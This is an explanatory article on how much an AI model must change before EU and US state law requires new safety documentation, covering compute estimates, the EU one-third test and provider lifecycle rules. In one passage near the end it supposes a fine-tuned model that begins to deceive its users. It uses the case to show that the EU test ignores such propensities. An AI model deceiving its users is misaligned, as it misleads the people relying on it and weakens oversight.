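# When an updated AI model needs new safety documentation: substantial modification thresholds in EU and US state law

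## How released models change, and which documents describe them

A substantial modification threshold is a legal test of how much an artificial intelligence (AI) model must change before someone has to write or revise its safety documentation. Such tests exist because models change after release. Developers keep training them, other companies adapt them for their own purposes, and the software around them changes. The European Union regulates general-purpose AI models, meaning models able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, through its AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most heavily trained models. The EU's test for companies that modify someone else's model depends on how much computation they use to modify it. The three state laws refer to a "substantially modified" model without defining the phrase.

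### Training, and how to measure it

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer feeds the model text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), measures how badly it predicts the next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

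Pre-training is the first and usually the largest round of training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe it as the foundational run, which uses a large amount of data to build a model's general capabilities. All later training of the same weights is post-training. This includes fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as legal contracts or examples of good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes attempts like the higher-rated ones more likely.

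Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. For most large language models a short formula gives a fair estimate of the total, the training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six is there because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes the token and about four more when the training procedure works out the correction. The Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. If a company then fine-tuned that model on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of a hundred novels, the fine-tuning would take 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the same formula,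 about 1/330,000 of the original training compute. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so the ratio depends only on the number of tokens.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission calculates about 10²³ FLOP for an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second, at 50% utilisation. It accepts either method, provided that the developer judges its estimate accurate to within 30%.

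The computation counted toward a model's total varies by law and purpose. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the Commission counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. To decide whether a model belongs in the EU's strictest class, models with systemic risk, it uses a wider, cumulative count. If a developer generates a hundred synthetic training examples, keeps ten and publishes none, this count includes the computation used to generate all hundred. It excludes safety tests and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. The state laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer, according to the California Department of Technology's page on the state's definitions.

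EU and state laws use these training compute totals to classify models. Under EU law, a total above 10²³ FLOP indicates that a model that generates language, or images or video from text, is a general-purpose AI model. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The state laws define a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as a "frontier model". Later training adds to the total, so a model can enter a stricter class after its release. The Commission therefore expects providers near the 10²⁵ threshold to keep monitoring their totals.

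### What can change after release

The commonest changes differ in whether they touch the weights at all.

| Change | What happens | Does it alter the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining by the developer | The developer adds pre-training or post-training and ships the result, under a new name or the old one | Yes |
| Fine-tuning by an outsider | Another company trains the model further on its own data | Yes |
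| New system prompt | The operator rewrites the standing instructions that precede every conversation | No |
| New tools | The operator connects the model to a search engine, a code interpreter or an email account | No |
| More computation at answer time | The operator lets the model work through longer reasoning, or generate many answers and keep the best | No |
| Altered safeguards | The developer retrains the model to refuse certain requests, or adds or removes a filter around it | Yes for refusal training, no for a filter |

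None of the changes in the "no" rows adds to training compute. A model that runs ten times longer on each question may use an enormous amount of computation over a year, but its training compute total under the formula above does not change.

Some changes to the weights require no training. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model costs less to run. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. The Commission mentions both, along with distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), as reasons why it is hard to distinguish one model from the next. In a merged model's cumulative compute total, the Commission includes the computation used to train each of the original models.

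It can also be unclear who made a change. An outsider can download openly published weights and train them on its own machines. It can also send its data through an API for fine-tuning on the developer's servers, in which case it never receives the weights. The Commission would decide such cases one by one, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

### The documents

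The oldest of these documents, the model card, began as a voluntary practice. It is a developer's public description of a model, covering its intended uses, some information about its training, and its test results. A system card is a longer public description that usually also covers the safeguards and the product around the model. Outside researchers often rely on these cards as their main source on how a developer tested its model before release.

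EU law requires technical documentation from a model's provider, meaning the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The European Commission divides this documentation into two sets in its published answers to common questions. The first covers architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, and the provider gives it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The second is for companies that build the model into their own products, and explains its intended tasks, technical requirements, inputs and outputs, and training data. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from both sets, unless the model carries systemic risk. All providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training.

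The EU's Code of Practice requires a further document, the Model Report, for models with systemic risk. Providers may sign the Code as one way of showing that they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories submit the report to the AI Office before release, and it covers the risks they identified, how they analysed and mitigated them, the model's behaviour and any external evaluations. They publish at most a summary, and only where publication would help to reduce risk.

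The state laws require a frontier developer (a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model) to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statute, which sets two tiers of content. Every frontier developer must list the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, its web address and a way to contact it. Only a large frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed routes, such as help with a biological weapon. A smaller frontier developer could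 therefore publish a complete report that contains no safety findings. A system card or model card, which is otherwise voluntary, satisfies the duty if it contains the required information.

### Who must document a change, and how large it must be

Discussions of these laws often conflate who must document a changed model with how large the change must be to require documentation. Suppose a software firm fine-tunes a model for chemistry and unintentionally makes it more useful to someone designing a toxin. The change clearly should be documented, but not necessarily by the firm, and the original developer may never learn of it. When a developer updates its own model, it is clearly responsible for any documentation, and the only dispute is whether the change is large enough to require it.

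Under the Commission's one-third test, the size of a modification decides whether a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider at all. A company that stays under the threshold will normally owe no documentation for the model. The state laws treat who has the duty and how large the change is more separately. They place the duty on frontier developers, a group that excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains this exclusion for New York. Whether a frontier developer's change is large enough to require new documentation then depends on what "substantially modified" means.

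If the threshold for new documentation is too high, documents end up describing a model that no longer exists. The AI Office then judges risks from tests on weights that nobody runs any more, and a company building a product relies on documented limitations that may no longer apply, or gets no warning of new ones. If the threshold is too low, developers have to write new documents for every minor adjustment. Staff who could be testing models write reports instead, and a reader faced with forty near-identical updates is likely to miss the one that matters.

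California's statute says that government and the public need "timely and accurate information", but also that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies that are not at the frontier. The European Commission gives more weight to the burden. It defends its high threshold by arguing that most fine-tuning should not trigger a provider's obligations, so that the great majority of developers can build on existing models without excessive regulation.

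That argument is weaker than it looks for models without systemic risk, because the Commission has already limited what must be documented. An outside modifier who crosses the threshold need only document the modification and its new training data, since the original provider's documentation covers the rest. The argument is stronger for models with systemic risk, because the modifier must also evaluate the model and assess and mitigate its risks. Testing is probably the larger expense for these models, and a company cannot know whether its change was trivial without some testing. A company can apply a threshold based on something like the amount of compute before it tests anything, but that measure is only a proxy.

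### When the rules apply

The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them, including through fines, only since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) page. By that date, California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on whether to update the definition of a frontier model, so the 10²⁶ threshold may change.

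The start dates in Illinois's law are less clear. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 7 July 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its core duties start on 1 January 2028, when large developers must begin publishing a standing framework for managing catastrophic risk across their models and hiring an independent auditor every year. But the clause on transparency reports in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no separate start date. Read literally, it could apply from January 2027, and large developers would then have to provide summaries of risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This gap may matter little in practice, because a company that already complies with California's law will have such a framework.

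## The EU compute test for companies that modify someone else's model

Under EU law, a company that fine-tunes another company's model must document the model only if the fine-tuning makes it a provider too. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that the AI Act does not specify who is responsible for a modified model or what kind of modification creates a new one. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, mentions only that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models".

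The European Commission tried to fill these gaps in section 3.2 of its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these duties, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Their download page listed no revision in May 2026.

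### From a "significant change" to one third

Section 3.2 applies to downstream modifiers, meaning anyone who changes a general-purpose model without being its original provider or acting on that provider's behalf. When a provider changes its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model. To become a provider, a downstream modifier must also place the changed model on the EU market. The Commission interprets this broadly to include offering the model through an API, or running it internally if a service to outside customers depends on it.

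Under the basic test, in paragraph 59, a modifier becomes a provider only by making a "significant change" to how general or how capable the model is, or to its systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights, that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through products built on them. The Commission draws on the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after an overhaul "aiming to modify its original performance, purpose or type". The Commission's own test depends on a modification's result, not its aim, so an accidental change can count.

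Under paragraph 60 of the July 2025 text (numbered 63 in some copies, although their cross-references use 60), an "indicative criterion" for becoming a provider is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats the significant change as the core test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than one third, so a company that read only the FAQ would conclude that compute is the whole test.

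A hypothetical model shows how much training this allows. Suppose it has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, the training took

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP,

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Each additional token costs 6 × 8 × 10⁹ = 4.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so a modifier would reach the threshold after 5 trillion more tokens. A company that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of a thousand novels, uses 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

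Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* ranks six ways of customising a model from light to heavy. Only the two heaviest, fine-tuning and distillation, involve training. The other four, which include adjusting the randomness of the output and connecting the model to a company's documents, count as zero compute under the one-third test, however much they change the model's output.

### When the modifier does not know the original figure

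Developers often keep their training compute secret, so paragraph 61 provides substitute thresholds, but only for a modifier who cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². Someone who downloads an open model whose developer has published the numbers of parameters and training tokens can estimate the compute with the formula, and so must use that estimate instead of a substitute threshold.

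Each substitute threshold is close to the lowest that a model in its class would normally have. If a modifier knows that the original model was trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is just over 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it rises with the original model's training compute. The substitute stays fixed, so a modifier who doesn't know the figure almost always faces a stricter test, especially for larger models.

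For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third is about 1.7 × 10²⁶, which is 50 times the substitute threshold. Suppose two companies each spend 10²⁵ FLOP on modifying this model. The first knows the original figure, calculates that it has used 2% of it, and does not become a provider. The second does not know the figure, so it has used three times its threshold and becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. For models without systemic risk, the gap between the two thresholds can be larger, approaching a factor of 100 when the original model was trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP.

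Erring on the strict side is defensible when the facts are missing, but it means that an original provider's customers could face a heavy set of duties only because the provider withheld one number.

### The fixed thresholds of the April 2025 draft

These substitutes resemble the Commission's first proposal. In April 2025 its AI Office published a consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, in which every threshold for modifiers was an absolute amount of compute. The AI Office proposed to presume that any model above 10²² FLOP that generates text or images was a general-purpose model. A modifier would have taken on the ordinary duties if it used more than a third of that amount, about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, regardless of the original model's size.

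If the original model already had systemic risk, the systemic-risk duties would have applied to a modifier who used more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. If it did not, the AI Office would have added the original model's compute to that of the modification, and the duties would have applied if the total exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and the modifier knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original model's compute.

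The table applies both versions to three hypothetical models. Each entry is the amount of modification compute, in FLOP, above which duties begin.

| Compute of the original | April draft: ordinary duties | April draft: systemic-risk duties | July text: original figure known | July text: original figure unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
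| 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (systemic risk) | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the April draft would have required documentation after about 70 billion further tokens of training, while the July text sets the threshold at 5 trillion. The fine-tune on 100 million tokens falls below both thresholds, at about a seven-hundredth of the April one. The change matters most for mid-sized modifications and very large original models.

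The Commission also dropped the rule that added the two amounts together, which left the gap shown in the middle row of the table. Suppose a company adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, enough for the Act to presume systemic risk in a new model. But the added compute is only 22% of the original, so the company does not become a provider under the one-third test. This can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. In April the AI Office had given a good reason for covering such cases, namely that the original provider had no duty to assess systemic risk, so nobody would have assessed it. Under the July text, the Commission would have to argue that the modification changed the model's systemic risk significantly even though it used less than a third of the original compute.

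The April draft also applied its figures to providers that modify their own models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the two versions and notes that the July text limits the compute threshold to downstream actors.

### Why the Commission chose a relative threshold

The European Commission gives a separate reason for each set of duties. A change of this size may matter to regulators and to companies that build on the model, which justifies new technical documentation. It has probably involved a lot of new data, which justifies a copyright policy and a summary of training content. If the original model has systemic risk, its provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a modification will alter that risk, so the modifier has to assess it.

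The last of these reasons implies, though the Commission does not say so, that if modifiers below the threshold need not assess systemic risk, the original provider must be able to foresee their modifications and allow for them in its own assessment. Whether that is realistic depends on how much a small fine-tune can change a model, which cannot be determined from compute alone.

In paragraph 63, the Commission explains why it measures compute relative to the original model. The compute needed to train on a given amount of data rises roughly in proportion to the model's number of parameters. A fixed threshold would therefore cover a company that trained a large model on a modest data set, but not one that trained a small model on the same data. The Commission wants to treat models equally regardless of size and avoid discouraging companies from modifying smaller ones.

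This argument supports adjusting for the number of parameters, but the one-third test also adjusts for how much data the original developer used, because training compute depends on both. When a modifier trains all the weights, the parameter count cancels out of the ratio, so using a third of the original compute means training on a third of the original number of tokens.

Figures in the Commission's own annex show the effect. The annex lists a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, and another with 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens. A modifier could add 12 trillion tokens to the smaller model before reaching the threshold, but only 4 trillion to the larger one. The Commission's stated aim of equal treatment does not explain this threefold difference. Perhaps a model trained on more data takes more new data to change, but the Commission does not make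 that argument.

The Commission says few modifications may currently meet the criterion. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" because it expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, published on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, also describes the thresholds as relatively high. In April the AI Office had gone further by assuming that no downstream modification at that time significantly changed systemic risk. The July guidelines do not repeat this assumption, and the Commission says its approach may change with technology and the market.

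### What counts as compute

The one-third test uses either the computation that directly updates the weights or, for models with systemic risk, the cumulative total, both described in the previous section. The European Commission generally includes in this total all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The two counts can differ widely for a modifier that generates its own training data. Suppose a company has a model write ten answers to each question, keeps the best one and trains on it. If the model writing the answers is the same size as the one being trained, each token of training data takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate (2 for each of the ten answers) and 6 to train on. The cumulative count is therefore about 26, while the narrower count is 6. If the company published its synthetic data, the cumulative count would also exclude the computation used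 to generate it. The Commission excludes this computation because published synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data.

The rule is less clear for reinforcement learning. The model must generate many attempts before the training procedure can adjust any weights, and the annex does not specify whether generating them "directly" contributes to the updates. A developer of a model without systemic risk could plausibly count the compute used for these attempts or leave it out.

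Even the cumulative total excludes compute used for safety tests, auxiliary scoring models, exploratory research that contributes only what the engineers learn from it, and, in distillation, the training of the parent model.

Distillation is one way to change a model substantially while using little compute that counts toward the one-third test. A modifier can fine-tune a modest model on the answers of a much stronger one and so transfer some of its abilities. The modifier may have to count the compute used to generate the answers, but not the far larger amount used to train the stronger model, because the training of parent models is excluded.

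Merging can have the opposite effect, because a merged model's total includes the training compute of each original. Averaging two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each takes almost no computation, but the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold for systemic risk. It is less clear whether the company that merged them meets the one-third test. The modification used 100% of the original model's training compute if the second model's training counts, and almost none if only the averaging counts. The Commission's rule on merged weights concerns a model's total, and the guidelines contain no equivalent rule for modifications.

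Companies must document the assumptions behind their estimates. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, which is wide enough to matter near the threshold. (In April the AI Office had offered to accept approximations without question only if they changed the result by less than 5%.) If the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model reports 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, the true figure may be between about 5.0 and 9.4 × 10²³. A third of that corresponds to between 3.5 and 6.5 trillion additional tokens. The error makes no difference for ordinary fine-tuning, which uses thousands of times less compute than the threshold.

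### What a new provider owes

For a model without systemic risk, the new provider only has to document its own modification. This limit comes from recital 109 of the Act, and the European Commission applies it to both sets of documentation. The copyright policy and the public summary of training content only have to cover the data used in the modification. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

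Recital 109 works best when complete documentation of the original model exists, which may not be the case. A provider of a free and open-source model without systemic risk need not draw up either set of documentation, although it must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. A company that modified such a model beyond the threshold and sold the result would have to document its own changes, but nobody would have been obliged to write the original technical documentation, including test results, that those changes are supposed to supplement.

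If the original model has systemic risk, becoming a provider has much heavier consequences. The Commission presumes that the modified model has the same class of capabilities as the original, so the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will be met. Companies normally plan their compute before a training run, so this deadline will often fall before the run has finished. The notification must give the amount of compute to two significant figures and explain how the company estimated it. Companies file it through EU SEND, a secure platform described on the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

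The new provider must evaluate the model, address its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. It may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. It cannot rely on safeguards it has added, and the duties still apply while the Commission considers the case. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

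The guidelines do not apply the limit in recital 109 to this risk assessment. In April, the European Commission said explicitly that the modifier would have to assess systemic risk anew for the whole modified model, using whatever information it had about the original. This is sensible because risk depends on how new training interacts with what the model could already do. But the Commission writes in its FAQ, without mentioning an exception, that a significant modification only creates obligations to document the modification. That is wrong for models with systemic risk, where an error would do the most harm.

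*GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), from the law firm Clifford Chance, concludes that the grace period for models released before August 2025 does not seem to protect a third party that significantly changes one of them once the duties have begun to apply. The modifier could then have to document its changes up to two years before the original provider has to document the underlying model.

A company that stays below the threshold still has some duties under the Act. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, quotes the Commission's position that a company that builds a general-purpose model into an AI system must meet the Act's requirements for systems, whether or not it counts as a provider of the model. Those requirements depend on the system's purpose and do not replace documentation of the changed model.

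### Cases the one-third test does not settle

The guidelines are written for a single modification by a single company, but a company may modify a model repeatedly. Suppose it trains the 8-billion-parameter model on another 1.5 trillion tokens every six months. Each run uses 10% of the original compute, so after four runs the company has used 40%. The Commission has not said whether to add the runs together. Paragraph 60 refers to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular, which supports assessing each run separately. However, the purpose of the test supports adding them, because the regulator and the customer both care how far the model on sale differs from the documented one. Without a rule, a company could avoid the obligations by dividing a large modification into smaller ones.

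When several companies modify a model in turn, the same problem is harder to solve. If one company adds 20% to the original compute and releases the result, and a second company adds another 20%, the final model has had 40% more training than the version its original provider documented, but neither modifier has passed the one-third threshold. The second company may not know what the first one did. Adding the two together would also be hard to justify in law, since the second company would owe documentation largely because of someone else's training. If the first company had crossed the threshold, it would be the provider of its modified version, and the second company would presumably measure its work against that version's total.

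When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it is hard to tell whether the customer or the developer is the modifier. The customer chooses the data and sells the product, while the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. As the previous section noted, the European Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If that makes the developer the modifier, every customer's fine-tune becomes part of the developer's own model, and the developer has to keep its documentation up to date for all of them. If the customer is the modifier, the one-third test applies and will almost never be met. For a model with systemic risk, 400 billion parameters and secret training compute, even the stricter substitute threshold would require the customer to train on about 1.4 trillion tokens, 14,000 times the size of the 100-million-token data set.

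CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, an undated news report, describes newer answers from the AI Office, in which responsibility may shift with the level of modification and with "operational control over the resulting system". A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API is more likely to control the resulting system than the weights, so this wording could change who is responsible in such cases.

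The most important open question is whether a modification far below the one-third compute threshold can still make someone a provider because it changes the model a great deal. The guidelines' wording allows this, since the test is whether the change is significant, the compute figure is only indicative, and the European Commission insists that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. The Commission also calls the 10²³ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models indicative, and says expressly that a model below it can exceptionally qualify. Section 3.2 has no such sentence about modifications. A company facing a fine would cite that omission, and the FAQ, to argue that it was entitled to rely on the number.

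Even on a generous reading, the test may miss some changes. It covers generality, capabilities and systemic risk, but does not mention propensities, meaning what a model tends to do as opposed to what it can do. If a company fine-tuned a model with systemic risk and it began to deceive its users, the Commission could call that a significant change in systemic risk. It probably could not do so for a less advanced model, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission would instead have to show that the model had become more general or more capable, and a model can become more dishonest without becoming either. In its April draft, the AI Office justified its threshold partly by an expected change in the model's "properties and behaviour". The corresponding passage in the July text refers only to "model properties".

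It is also hard in practice to show that a small modification changed a model significantly, because someone has to test the modified model and compare it with the original. A company below the threshold has no duty as a model provider to do this, and it has a reason not to, since the results could show that it counts as a provider. The original provider may never see the modified version. The Commission can request information and carry out its own evaluations, but it first needs a reason to investigate.

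Hacker and Holweg would address this by combining a compute threshold with a structured review of the risks that a modification introduces or increases. For now, unclear cases will probably be settled in private. CADE reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify after August 2026, with formal powers reserved for cases where discussion fails. These discussions can resolve a question for the company involved, but they give other modifiers no published decision to follow.

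## EU duties when a provider updates its own model

Under section 2.2 of the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model retrained by its own provider almost always counts as the same model. The provider therefore needs to revise the existing documents rather than prepare the full set that a new model requires.

### The lifecycle rule

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pre-training run. Any later changes by the provider, or by someone acting for it, are part of the same lifecycle, whether they happen before or after release. Orrick summarizes such changes as "never a new model". A provider could use twice the original training compute on reinforcement learning and still have the same model, whereas an outsider who did so would far exceed the one-third threshold.

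The word "lifecycle" comes from two recitals that concern only models with systemic risk. The European Commission extends it to all general-purpose models and uses it to define what a single model is. The Commission reads "model" broadly because techniques such as merging and distillation make it harder to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

This reading fits poorly with the recital about models modified "into new models", which does not distinguish between providers and outsiders. The Commission quotes that recital only when discussing outsiders. The Court of Justice could take a different view.

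The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026. The 2025 text has the same day and month, so the year is probably a mistake rather than a sign of a revised version.

### The test in the April 2025 draft

The AI Office used the term "lifecycle" in its April 2025 consultation draft, which already treated the large pre-training run as the lifecycle's starting point. The final July guidelines differ from that draft mainly by omitting material. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, another law-firm commentary, incorrectly presents "lifecycle" as a new term in the final guidelines.

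The European Commission's draft separated "distinct models" from "model versions". A provider would have had a distinct model if it carried out another large pre-training run, or if its modification used more compute than a fixed threshold. The thresholds, which the draft also set for outside modifiers, were about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for the ordinary duties and about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the systemic-risk duties.

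The lower figure was small for a large model. Training a model with 400 billion parameters takes 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP per token, so the provider would have reached that figure after about 1.4 billion tokens, the text of some 14,000 novels. Reaching the higher figure would have taken a thousand times as much training. An update between the two figures would have made the model count as new for technical documentation but not for systemic risk.

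An update below both figures would have produced a new version of the same model, and the provider would still have had to update the technical documentation when it made that version available. The July guidelines say instead that the provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle. This wording no longer ties the update to a particular moment, although it sounds more demanding.

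The AI Office had warned in April that this part of the draft was especially likely to change. The European Commission has explained its broad reading of "model", but it gives no specific reason in the guidelines for dropping the thresholds. It may have dropped them partly because almost every serious update to a frontier model would have passed the lower one. A duty to write new documents each time might also have discouraged providers from releasing small safety fixes. On the other hand, a compute threshold is easier to apply for a provider, which knows exactly how much compute it has used, than for an outsider, who often can't find out.

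### What follows from treating the model as the same

Because there is no threshold, the provider's duties apply in principle to every update, however small. The European Commission expects the provider to keep the technical documentation current and to apply its copyright policy throughout the model's life. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also assess and mitigate that risk continuously, with more thorough measures at regular intervals and before key decisions.

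The compute a provider uses to update its own model also counts toward the model's total. In the previous section's example, an outside company added 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ and did not become a provider. But if the original provider adds the same amount, the total passes 10²⁵ and the provider must notify the Commission.

If the Commission has accepted that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP has no systemic risk, the provider must notify the Commission again after a "substantial change" in any of the facts behind that decision. Further training that raised the model's test scores to the level of the most advanced models would presumably qualify. This is the only part of the guidelines that applies a substantial-change test to a provider's own update, and the test covers facts about the model as well as its compute.

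The lifecycle rule is also relevant to the grace period, which gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) says the rule supports an argument that a provider keeps this extra time after modifying the model. The argument is stronger than the paper suggests, because the European Commission says the transitional period covers such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A provider could release a much more capable update of a July 2025 model in 2026 and still have until August 2027 to complete its documents. It would lose the extra time if the release came from a new large pre-training run, so it has a reason to describe the release as an update.

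### When training continues from old weights

The April draft stated explicitly that another large pre-training run makes a new model. The July text does not, but Clifford Chance infers it, and the inference is sound because each lifecycle starts with such a run. However, developers do not always start again from random weights. They can also train a finished model on more data of the same broad kind, which engineers call continued pre-training.

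The European Commission calls the large pre-training run "foundational" but does not say whether the weights must start random or how much data the run must use. A provider could argue that any training of existing weights is development "downstream" of the original run, and therefore an update. A regulator could answer that a second run of similar size and purpose is just as foundational as the first.

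A passage in the annex on counting compute helps the regulator. When a developer creates a model by integrating existing weights, for instance by starting a training run from them, the compute spent on those weights counts toward the model's total. The Commission evidently accepts that a model can be created this way. But the passage only covers which compute to count and gives no test for when the result is a new model.

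The developer of the 8-billion-parameter model from the previous section trained it on 15 trillion tokens. If the developer adds 300 billion tokens of recent web text, 2% of the original total, that counts as an update on either reading. If it adds another 15 trillion tokens of broad data, it is hard to see why only the first half of the training should count as foundational. The guidelines give no figure for the cases in between.

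It is also unclear whether a small model distilled from a large one counts as a separate model. The small model has its own weights and may never have gone through the large model's pre-training, which suggests that it is separate. But the Commission lists distillation among the techniques by which a provider develops "a model", which suggests that the two could be the same model. A provider's family of large, medium and small models could therefore count as one model or three.

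A product's name does not determine whether its model counts as new or as an update. A provider may give an update a new version number, or keep an old name for a model it pre-trained from scratch.

### Updating the technical documentation

Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate on 1 August 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) provides a Model Documentation Form for the technical documentation required of all providers except those exempt as open-source. Providers that sign the chapter must record all the information listed in the form but may use another layout. One set of documentation can list several publicly available versions of a model.

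Signatories update this documentation to reflect "relevant changes", including those that come with an updated version of the same model. They keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Each edition of the form has a version number and a date, so an official could in principle see what the provider had recorded at any given time.

The chapter sets no deadline for an update and does not define "relevant". Presumably a change is relevant if it makes an entry in the form wrong, but the form has no entries for test results, capabilities or behaviour. It covers matters such as the model's architecture and size, intended uses, training process and data, and the compute and energy used. The Act mentions evaluation results as part of the technical documentation, but the Code covers them in its chapter on systemic risk. If that is what "relevant" means,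 a provider could update a model without systemic risk, make it noticeably less reliable at medical questions, and correct the form by revising a few lines about training.

Companies that build products on the model receive their part of the current documentation without having to ask. That part includes the types and sources of the training data, but not the description of the training process or the amount of compute. The companies can request further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the provider normally has 14 days to supply it. Such requests mainly help companies that have already noticed that the model behaves differently, because the chapter doesn't require the provider to announce a change in behaviour.

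### Updating the public summary of training content

The timetable for updating the summary of training content is firmer. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a provider that trains its model on additional data must update the summary every six months if the new data changes the summary's content, or sooner if the change is "materially significant". The provider dates the update and publishes the new summary alongside the modified model. The Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) also has a field for the summary's version, with links to earlier versions so the public can compare them.

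Clifford Chance notes that the summary covers data from all stages of training, including fine-tuning. The provider describes the data by source, such as public data sets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped data, it lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. These details are useful to a newspaper that wants to know whether a provider used its articles, but they reveal very little about safety, since two updates with the same sources can have quite different effects on a model. The update rule also does not apply to a change that involves no training data, such as a new tool or a longer reasoning time.

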